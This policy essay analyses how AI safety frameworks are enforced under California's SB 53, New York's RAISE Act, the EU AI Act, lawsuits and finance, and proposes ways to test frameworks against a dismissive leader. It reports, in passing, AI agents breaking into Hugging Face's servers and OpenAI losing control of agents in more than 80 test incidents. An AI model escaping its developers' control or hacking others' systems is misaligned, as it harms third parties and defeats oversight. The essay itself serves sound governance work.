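California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first state law to give frameworks legal force. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluation and the risks of using models internally. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments by the day it releases a model, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The act covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, so it doesn't cover a dangerous model that took less computing power to train.

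New York's RAISE Act copies most of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Wiley Rein, 2026), and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. Illinois also has such a law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

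The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, whatever the providers' own frameworks promise. A company that doesn't sign the voluntary Code of Practice has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Meta declined to sign in 2025 but has the same duties.

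| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a detailed framework and follow it | Evaluate models and reduce systemic risks |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new state office for filings | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
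| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |
| Penalties so far | None known | Not yet in force | None known |

The Commission can also ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it for refusing. Neither state law lets an official do this on the grounds that the model is dangerous.

Both states set lower penalties than earlier versions of their laws had proposed. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the maximum penalty in SB 53 fell from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes a similar cut in New York, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

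SB 53 did not apply to its first big test, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the incident fell outside both the disclosure and the enforcement rules, and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. The act's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain this. Most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage). A model that deceives its developer can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Hundreds of AI agents can therefore break into another company's servers without the developer having to report it. Scott Wiener, who wrote the act, now considers the gap a mistake, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI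 hacks*.

### The reward for promising less

A law that makes a company follow its own safety framework gives the company a reason to promise less. Suppose Larkfield promises to run ten named tests before every release, while its rival Marlow promises to test "as appropriate". If both run the same eight tests on their next models, Larkfield has broken its framework and could face a penalty, while Marlow has complied. Larkfield's lawyers will probably notice this at the next annual review and recommend Marlow's wording, even if the chief executive takes the risks seriously.

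The ambiguous wording behind the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute probably made SB 53 harder to enforce as well. A prosecutor would have had to persuade a judge that the stricter reading was the only reasonable one. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke the act by releasing the model without the disputed safeguards, but California does not appear to have brought a case.

SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Larkfield's chief executive sincerely believes the April model is harmless and would easily meet the good-faith condition. A case over a public assurance would therefore depend on whether that belief was reasonable, and the main evidence would be the company's own limited test results. The duty to follow the framework has no such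 exception, so if Larkfield skips a test the framework names, the chief executive's sincerity is no defence. This makes precise wording matter more under SB 53 than it did before, and also gives a dismissive leader a reason to remove it.

Legislators can counter this by setting a minimum level of detail. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, and the state's new office could define that phrase. California requires only a description of the company's approach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, lists how much detail to require among the choices the state still has to make. The EU's Code goes further on one point by requiring signatories to define levels of risk by measurable capabilities, including at least one level that no current model has reached.

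Courts already tend to read an unclear insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it, and a statute could require them to read frameworks the same way, so that ambiguous wording would count against the company. But a company could respond by stating very clearly that it promises almost nothing, so the rule works only alongside a required minimum set of commitments.

### Strong promises in one document, legal duties in another

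A company can limit its legal exposure more neatly by keeping a separate compliance document, as OpenAI and Anthropic both do. To comply with California's law, OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework rather than its more ambitious Preparedness Framework. It describes the Frontier Governance Framework as designed to meet "baseline legal requirements".

The difference matters for OpenAI's promise to use safeguards while developing a Critical model, the promise under which it slowed Astra. In the compliance document, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with unacceptable risks until further safeguards "sufficiently minimize" them. The document allows development to continue when the risks are acceptable, but doesn't expressly require OpenAI to stop when they are not. It covers released models but only some internal uses. OpenAI says only that it "may" consult outside experts.

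If a future chief executive of OpenAI ignored the Preparedness Framework's Critical level during training, California's attorney general would first have to argue that the document counts as a framework under SB 53. That argument is reasonable because the act defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Preparedness Framework fits that description whatever OpenAI calls it. OpenAI could answer that the act requires only one framework and that it has published a different document to meet that requirement. No court seems to have decided the point.

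The attorney general would have an easier case if OpenAI had publicly claimed to be following the Preparedness Framework, because the ban on misleading statements covers any claim about how a company manages catastrophic risk. The ban gives the framework some legal force even though it is voluntary, but a leader can reduce that force by saying less about compliance.

A decent argument for keeping two documents is that companies would announce fewer experimental safeguards if each one carried a possible fine. Larkfield could keep its research methods in a voluntary document and still include in its legal framework the duties to run the named tests, publish the results and obtain the safety committee's consent. Those are the duties a dismissive leader most wants to escape, and they are precise enough for a court to apply.

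### Older laws that need no framework

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under older laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested dangerous models under strict control but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The case followed an investigation and a subpoena, which the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced at the end of September.

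California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, 27 of which it had disclosed publicly (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to change OpenAI's practices. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit seems to single the company out over a problem every major developer has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on these claims yet.

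A $2,500 penalty can add up to a large total because it applies to each violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each violation. To reach $100 million against both OpenAI defendants, the state would have to prove 20,000 violations.

Deception law has the same weakness as SB 53, since it doesn't reach a company that has promised nothing. The nuisance claim depends instead on whether the company's conduct interferes with rights the public shares, so it could be more useful against a leader who has removed the framework's commitments. It is also less predictable, because a judge would have to decide how much testing is enough without written commitments to compare it with.

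Other plaintiffs have brought similar suits. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). According to Faegre Drinker (2026), the suit alleges deceptive practices in launching ChatGPT and disregard of safety warnings. Naming the chief executive matters because a company can pay a fine without its leader losing anything. On 12 November, a coalition of advocacy groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development (LAist, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). A judge may be less willing to order that than to make a company run the tests it promised, because it is a much larger demand.

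### Investors, customers, insurers and lenders

Securities law punishes companies that mislead investors, including about safety. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after two crashes. Its former chief executive paid $1 million. A separate shareholder suit against Boeing's directors for failing to oversee safety settled for $237.5 million. No comparable penalty for breaking an AI safety framework is publicly known, but Anthropic's listing in November 2026 makes one more plausible.

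Someone who sincerely dismisses the risks has a partial defence here too. The US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an honestly held opinion is generally not a false statement of fact, though it can mislead if the speaker leaves out how little supports it. Investors would therefore find it hard to challenge "We believe our models are safe", but they could disprove a false factual claim such as "We ran all ten tests". They would also have to show that the falsehood cost them money, which is difficult if skipping safety tests raises the share price for years.

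Contracts can impose consequences without a statute. A bank that buys Larkfield's models could insist on a right to cancel if Larkfield loses its outside evaluator. For sales to the US government, the False Claims Act allows triple damages against a contractor that knowingly makes false claims for payment, and an insider can bring the case. The rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million in 2022 to settle such a case about its cybersecurity. An agency could similarly make compliance with a safety framework a term of its contract, though this is still only a proposal. Federal contracts can also remove consequences, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with their terms.

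**Insurance** is priced on the insurer's own estimate of the risk, so a chief executive who thinks catastrophe impossible still has to pay the premium. But the premium reflects only the losses the policy covers, which may be a small share of the possible harm. If Larkfield has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm and buys $1 billion of cover, the expected harm is $1 billion, but the insurer expects to pay only $10 million and will price the policy accordingly. Insurers may also be unwilling to offer cover. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large ones had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from corporate policies. Requiring developers to carry catastrophe cover is so far only an idea.

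Loan agreements contain covenants, promises that let the lender raise the interest rate or demand its money back if the borrower breaks them. Nobody seems to have tied one to a safety framework. If Larkfield borrowed $20 billion to build data centres, the agreement could add half a percentage point of interest while any safety report was overdue. The extra interest would start automatically and come to $100 million a year, or about $1.9 million a week. A right to demand the whole $20 billion back would frighten any chief executive more, but the lender wants to be repaid and would probably waive the breach for a fee. Larkfield's founder could reduce that problem by requiring the safety committee's consent to any waiver.

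### What a week's head start is worth

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what the company gains from the breach. The chance must therefore exceed the gain divided by the fine.

Suppose Larkfield has grown into one of the largest developers, with steady revenue of $52 billion a year, or $1 billion a week. A new model would raise revenue by a tenth, so each week of earlier release brings in another $100 million. The successor released the April model about 13 weeks before the safeguards would have been ready, so the early release was worth about $1.3 billion.

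| Maximum fine | Amount | Chance needed to deter a 1-week head start | Chance needed to deter a 13-week head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Impossible | Impossible |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | Impossible | Impossible |
| EU AI Act, 3% of revenue | $1.56 billion | 6.4% | 83% |

Even if California were certain to catch Larkfield, a $1 million fine would offset only the first hour and 41 minutes of a head start. The original maximum of $10 million would have offset about 17 hours. The state could allege several violations, but it would need to prove 100, at $1 million each, to offset one week. The loan covenant would also fall far short of offsetting the head start, although the lender would notice every late report.

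The EU's maximum fine is much larger, but the table overstates how strongly it deters. The Commission can impose the full 3% only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and regulators rarely start at the maximum. If it imposed a tenth of that, the probability of a fine would have to be at least 64% to deter a release one week early, and even a certain fine would not deter a release 13 weeks early. The fine is also based on the previous year's revenue. If Larkfield's revenue had doubled since then, the maximum would be $780 million, half what it would be on current revenue, while the gain from an early release would be the same.

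Measuring the gain by profit instead of revenue lowers the estimate, perhaps by half or more, but the American fines are still too small to deter. Taking away the profits, as California is trying to do with OpenAI, helps more but doesn't deter by itself, because a company with a 50% chance of getting caught still expects to keep half of what it gained. A court order to withdraw the model would work better because it ends the company's head start.

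These figures leave out lost customers, departing staff and legal bills, which may well worry a board more than the fine. Still, given the figures, the main value of the state laws seems to be that they make a broken promise a legal violation. Under SB 53, an official can investigate that violation and other plaintiffs can cite it. A chief executive who wants to be able to say that the company obeys the law will care about a violation even if the fine is only $1 million.

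### When the enforcer is dismissive too

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the act doesn't require one to do so. California elects its attorney general, so a single election could leave every framework in the state without an enforcer even though the law remained in force. Attorney General Bonta's office has been hiring technical experts for an AI oversight programme, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. A successor who thought the risks were imaginary could reassign those experts, as hostile officials have done in federal agencies.

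An enforcer could also gradually lose its independence, because few people understand these models well enough to regulate them, and regulators and companies both hire from that small group. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. None of these moves suggests misconduct.

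The federal government opposes much of this regulation. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that on 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". An order alone generally can't override state laws. Zhang and colleagues point out that preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, usually takes an act of Congress. Congress does not appear to have passed one for frontier AI, and New York's law is still due to take effect in January. The new Congress that meets that month could settle whether state laws stand. A federal statute with strict duties would give frameworks a stronger basis than any state can, but one that displaced the state laws and left enforcement to a reluctant agency would be worse for frameworks than no federal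 statute. SB 53 itself provides that federal law can displace it.

Having several enforcers reduces the dependence on any one of them. If each of three states independently has a 30% chance of having a dismissive enforcer, the chance that all three do is 0.3³, or 2.7%. But if there is also a 20% chance that Congress displaces all three at once, the chance of having no willing enforcer rises to about 22%, and adding a fourth state would hardly lower it. Adding a different kind of enforcer, such as the European Commission or a lender, would help much more. State attorneys general have already acted together on the Hugging Face incident. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes one such effort.

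Members of the public could enforce the laws if officials would not, but neither California nor New York lets them sue a company for violating its framework. The US Clean Water Act of 1972 lets citizens sue a polluter after 60 days' notice if the government has not acted, and they can often prove the case from the polluter's own discharge reports. A similar right for AI could cover only missing documents and skipped tests that the framework names. The plaintiff would get legal fees and an order to comply but no damages, so there would be little profit in weak claims. A judge could decide most cases by checking whether the company met its deadlines.

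The third approach is to make it lawful to operate only if the company has taken a required step, so that an idle regulator doesn't excuse it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, for example, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement now contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts. If it also had to include an up-to-date safety report, a developer would be operating illegally from the day its report expired. Someone would still have to enforce that, and the office's own fine for failing to file is up to $1,000 a day. But Larkfield's customers, auditors and insurers would know that it was operating illegally, and some of them would have to act on it.

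New York also charges developers for the cost of running its new office, so the office depends less on legislators for money. This protects the office only as long as the officials in charge bill the developers, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding had the same weakness.

### Cost, overlap and error

Each additional enforcer adds paperwork. A serious incident could require a report to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. The EU's Code sets limits of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The people writing these reports may be the ones who should be containing the model. California and New York both allow their officials to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, and they could extend this to each other's reports. A shared form would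 save work without letting any state's enforcer veto the others.

Having several enforcers also makes it more likely that a company that kept its promises will be wrongly pursued. If three enforcers each have an independent 5% chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one does is about 14%. This is tolerable when the likely result is an order to publish a document, but much less so when it is a fine of 3% of revenue. Large penalties should therefore depend on facts that are easy to establish, such as whether a test took place, while disputed judgments about danger should lead only to milder remedies.

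Safety researchers probably worry most that punishment discourages candour. OpenAI published detailed accounts of its failures in 2026, and those accounts have become evidence against it. A dismissive leader at another company could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to investigate. The EU's Code partly addresses this by not treating an incident report as an admission of wrongdoing. A statute could go further and fine a company less for an incident it reports on time than for one it hides. The reduction would have to be large, because a company that hides an incident may never be fined at all. If investigators find one hidden incident in five, reporting is cheaper on average only when the fine for hiding an incident is more than five times the fine for reporting it.

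## Testing a framework against a hostile administration

A lender, regulator or new safety committee member who plans to rely on a framework needs to know which of its commitments would survive a change of leader. Examining each commitment separately works better than judging the document by its general tone, because most frameworks mix commitments that would hold with ones that would lapse unnoticed.

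### Six questions for each commitment

1. Who decides whether it applies?
2. What happens if nobody acts?
3. Who outside management would know about a breach?
4. How soon would they know?
5. What does it take to repeal the commitment?
6. What does a breach cost?

A commitment is binding if it applies automatically or on the decision of someone the chief executive doesn't control, and if the chief executive can neither repeal it alone nor ignore it without serious consequences. Any other commitment fails visibly if people outside management would learn of a breach within about a month, and silently if they would not. The limit is about a month because OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first warning about its abilities.

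A leader who wants to escape a commitment can break it openly, repeal it, comply in form only, or make sure it never applies. The tester should assume the leader will choose whichever of these would attract the least notice, and classify the commitment on that basis. It also helps to split clauses that combine a checkable act with an uncheckable quality. For example, "Publish a candid report every six months" sets a schedule that anyone can check, but hardly anyone can tell whether the report is candid.

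Two clauses from Anthropic's policy show how the questions work.

| Question | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Obtain an external review of a significantly redacted report on a "highly capable" model |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether it applies? | Nobody, since the date is fixed | The company, by concluding that the model is highly capable |
| What happens if nobody acts? | The deadline passes | No review takes place |
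| Who outside management would know? | Anyone | Perhaps some employees who read the full report |
| How soon? | The next day | Possibly never |
| What does repeal take? | Board approval, after consulting the Trust | The same |
| What does a breach cost? | Bad publicity and questions from the board | Nothing, because no breach has occurred |
| Result | Fails visibly | Fails silently |

This comparison of Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's assumes that each company gets a new chief executive who dismisses the risks and fills every post that the framework doesn't reserve for someone else. The directors and trustees stay and take the risks seriously, but they act only on the information that reaches them and don't investigate on their own. The comparison uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy and version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI is rewriting but does not appear to have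 replaced as of early December 2026. It leaves out powers that exist only in a charter or an outside agreement.

### Anthropic's version 3.4

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any release plans that follow. The officer also interprets the policy and oversees its resources. The policy has no rule about who appoints the officer, so a chief executive who dismisses the risks could probably choose someone who agrees. The two would then decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, whether the clauses about competitors require a delay, and how much money is "sufficient", and a failure in any of these commitments would give no visible sign.

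The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report, the decision and the internal feedback promptly after approval. If nothing arrived for six months, they would notice that this duty was being neglected. Their approval is required only when a comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, and a leader who considers the risk negligible does not need that comparison.

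The Trust's right to request an external review is the document's best protection against a hostile administration. Management doesn't decide whether it applies, the Trust must approve the reviewers, and a chief executive who refused would be defying the body that elects most of the board. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, and they may criticise both the report and the company's conduct during the review. The clause requires a leader to undergo the review but not to act on the reviewers' comments.

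Anthropic's policy requires that at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report. They would notice if it stopped coming, but the policy doesn't specify how Anthropic selects them, so a leader could choose 200 people who have never worked on safety. Staff can also report breaches anonymously, and the board gets quarterly updates on those reports. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, staff must be able to send it to at least one director. The policy has no such rule for complaints about the chief executive.

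Anthropic must commission a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a company that sent empty reports to the right people on time would pass. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the result or let anyone else pick the reviewer. Because the timing is approximate, a leader could delay the review for months without clearly breaching the policy.

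Anthropic's safety roadmap is easier to monitor because the company keeps the original wording of each goal. It describes the goals as public targets rather than hard commitments, so the count below excludes them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves a February 2026 goal to build an internal system that finds ways around Anthropic's weapons filters at least as well as outside bounty hunters do. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and declared the goal met on 6 October. Readers have to trust Anthropic's comparison with the bounty results, but they could see at once if a successor replaced such a goal with an easier one.

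A leader's conduct reveals little about what a framework's text requires, as recent events at Anthropic show. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy just before its listing. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Version 3.4 of the policy requires a delay only in two scenarios involving competitors. Otherwise Anthropic promises to "strongly consider" pausing, so a successor who dismisses the risks could briefly consider a pause, decide against it and still comply.

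Anthropic recommends something stronger for the industry as a whole. It thinks that once models can automate research, developers will probably need internal controls on their use that even a chief executive can't bypass. But this is one of the recommendations Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

### OpenAI's version 2

OpenAI is unusually explicit that the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The same person appoints the chair and members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms. A new leader could therefore fill the group with sympathetic members within a year without dismissing anyone. Replacing them might not even be necessary, because leadership can decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster".

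OpenAI's board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Anthropic's policy gives its board no such express power over an ordinary release. The weakness in OpenAI's arrangement is that management has no deadline for telling the Safety and Security Committee about a decision, although the committee gets "visibility into processes" and can demand reports. The directors might learn of a release on launch day and of a risky internal use much later.

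Astra tested the most demanding clause in OpenAI's framework. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI slowed Astra's development in August, and on 1 September it declared in *Path to Astra* both that the model was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

On a literal reading of the framework, the duty to halt may never have applied, because OpenAI confirmed the danger and approved the safeguards on the same day. OpenAI still slowed down weeks before the confirmation, which that reading did not require. A leader who dismisses the risks could postpone the confirmation in the same way without slowing down. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it did not do so.

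Under Version 2, a leader could also use careless rivals to justify weaker safeguards without announcing it. The clause on lowering safeguards to match competitors requires a public announcement, but the advisory group already considers the risk from other companies' models when it first judges whether safeguards are sufficient, so a leader could lower the standard at that stage.

OpenAI promises to publish test results for major releases. The text sets no date, but a missing report would be obvious at launch. Employees may request a summary of the results, with limits for highly sensitive information. Outside testing happens only if OpenAI considers it warranted and feasible.

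In practice OpenAI now goes further. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce have begun evaluating its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement has rules on disputes, conversations with employees and publication. But it is a pilot, and a chief executive could let it end without changing the framework. If OpenAI's rewritten framework guaranteed the assessors' access, removing them would at least be a visible breach.

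To amend version 2, OpenAI needs a recommendation from the advisory group and a decision by the chief executive. The text does not require a board vote or advance notice. OpenAI also commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year, so a review of the current version, dated 15 April 2025, was due by April 2026. If OpenAI held that review and changed nothing, readers could not tell from its website that the review had happened.

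### The two designs compared

| Commitment | Anthropic 3.4 | OpenAI version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Declare that a model has crossed a threshold | Silent | Silent |
| Halt or delay until safeguards are ready | Silent | Silent |
| Tell the board about decisions | Visible | Silent |
| Let the board overrule the chief executive | None | Binding* |
| Limit the use of rivals as an excuse | Silent | Silent |
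| Publish results | Visible | Visible |
| Obtain outside review or testing when management finds that it is needed | Silent | Silent |
| Answer demands for a review or information from a body above management | Binding | Visible |
| Give staff access to results | Visible | Visible* |
| Commission a yearly outside check on compliance | Silent | None |
| Handle staff reports of breaches | Visible* | Silent |
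| Provide enough resources | Silent | Silent |
| Follow a set procedure for changing the text | Binding* | Silent* |
| **Total binding** | **2** | **1** |
| **Total failing visibly** | **4** | **3** |
| **Total failing silently** | **6** | **8** |
| **No such commitment** | **1** | **1** |

The choice of thirteen commitments and the classification of each are judgments based on the published wording. The five marked with an asterisk were the hardest to classify. OpenAI's board constrains the chief executive only if it uses its power, and Anthropic's amendment procedure is a constraint only if the board is willing to refuse. An OpenAI employee who is refused a summary might not know whether the exception for sensitive information applied. Anthropic's directors would notice if a quarterly update never came, but not if a complaint was left out of one. Outsiders would probably notice a new version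 of OpenAI's framework, but they couldn't tell whether the advisory group had reviewed it.

The results depend heavily on the directors. If they dismiss the risks too, neither company has a binding commitment left. Five of Anthropic's commitments would fail visibly and seven silently, while two of OpenAI's would fail visibly and ten silently. Anthropic's board could repeal the Trust's right to request reviews after only consulting the Trust, although the company would have to publish the change by the day it took effect. The Trust would then be left with its power to replace directors, which comes from the charter.

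The commitments differ greatly in importance, so the totals do not grade the frameworks. The two most important are recognising a dangerous model and stopping until it is safe, and in both frameworks these fail without any visible sign. Anthropic's lead comes mostly from clauses that spread information. OpenAI has the clearer power to reverse a bad decision but does less to ensure that anyone hears of it in time.

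Some gaps would take only a sentence each to close. Anthropic could let the Trust, as well as the company, conclude that a model is highly capable, so that the compulsory external review no longer depends on management. OpenAI could require every release decision to reach the committee two weeks before launch. Making the consequences of a breach more serious is harder, because both companies keep their legal duties in separate documents. Anthropic, for example, uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves California's statutory definition to its compliance framework.

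### What the scorecards measure

Existing scorecards assess the quality of frameworks rather than how they would hold up under a hostile administration. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria for how well a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. Even a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would reach only a little over half of the possible score, so the frameworks fall short even of what a careful leader should have written down.

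The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers conduct as well as documents. It found that it was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives, which comes close to addressing the question of who decides.

Both scorecards grade what companies have written or are doing now, and neither is designed to predict what would survive a new leader. Larkfield's framework, for example, had the same wording in December as in January, so a score based on the text would not have changed while the testing collapsed. An index that considered conduct might have marked Larkfield down for its late October report, but by then the April model had been on sale for months.

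A framework can also score well and do badly on the six questions, or the reverse. One with carefully defined thresholds, detailed safeguards and a firm promise to pause would do well against most criteria, even if the chief executive decided whether each of them applied. A two-page framework that obliged the company to give all its test results to an independent committee every month would score badly but survive a hostile administration rather well. It might also have the wrong tests, which the six questions can't detect because a useless promise can still be binding. A company therefore needs the scorecard to find commitments that are missing or poorly designed, and the six questions to find which of the others depend on goodwill.

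### Rehearsing the takeover

A tester working from the framework's text will miss some of the ways to get around it, and a company can find more of them by having staff play a leader who dismisses the risks. Larkfield's founder might organise the exercise as follows.

1. Two or three people who know the company well, ideally including someone from the product side, play the new chief executive. They get the real test results for a past model and one simulated year. Their aim is to release the model early and spend as little as possible on safety without causing a scandal.
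2. They may use any power the chief executive really has, including appointments and budgets. For each move they write the memo that would justify it.
3. Other people play the safety committee, an outside evaluator, a regulator and a journalist. They receive only the documents that those people would get, on the dates they would get them.
4. A referee records each evasion, whether anyone noticed it, and how long that took.
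5. The observers also work through a second year in which a conscientious leader runs the company, without knowing which year is which.

The honest year shows how often the observers raise false alarms. Suppose they notice 5 of the leader's 12 evasions within a month, but also object to 4 of 12 ordinary decisions in the honest year. They are then barely distinguishing evasions from honest decisions, and they need better evidence rather than more vigilance. If they object to none of the honest decisions, the founder can focus on redrafting the clauses that allowed the seven evasions they missed.

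Anthropic pays people to find ways around its weapons filters and used their results as a benchmark for its own team. A company could offer similar rewards to outside lawyers and critics who find a way to make its framework ineffective without visibly breaking it. It could also run small live drills. Larkfield, for example, might withhold a routine report with the committee chair's agreement and count the days until another member asked for it. OpenAI gave safety drills a lower priority in version 2 of its framework because it preferred to keep attacking its technical safeguards. Those attacks are valuable, but they don't test whether a committee would notice that its reports had stopped.

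A rehearsal will probably make a framework look stronger than it is. The observers know that something may be wrong and have set aside the day to look for it, whereas a real committee has other business and some trust in the people it works with. The players don't risk their jobs or share options by objecting. A day's exercise also can't reproduce slow changes, such as two years of staff departures or a committee gradually coming to share management's view. Staff who take the risks seriously may also play the sceptic as a villain, when a real sceptic is likely to be reasonable, well liked and right about some of the tests. Inviting people who do think the framework is excessive would help.

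The written record of the test is itself a risk, because it would show the successor ways to evade the framework that they might otherwise miss. The founder should fix the gaps quickly and leave the record with the safety committee. The committee also needs the right to repeat the test after every major amendment, since a chief executive who dismisses the risks is unlikely to order it.
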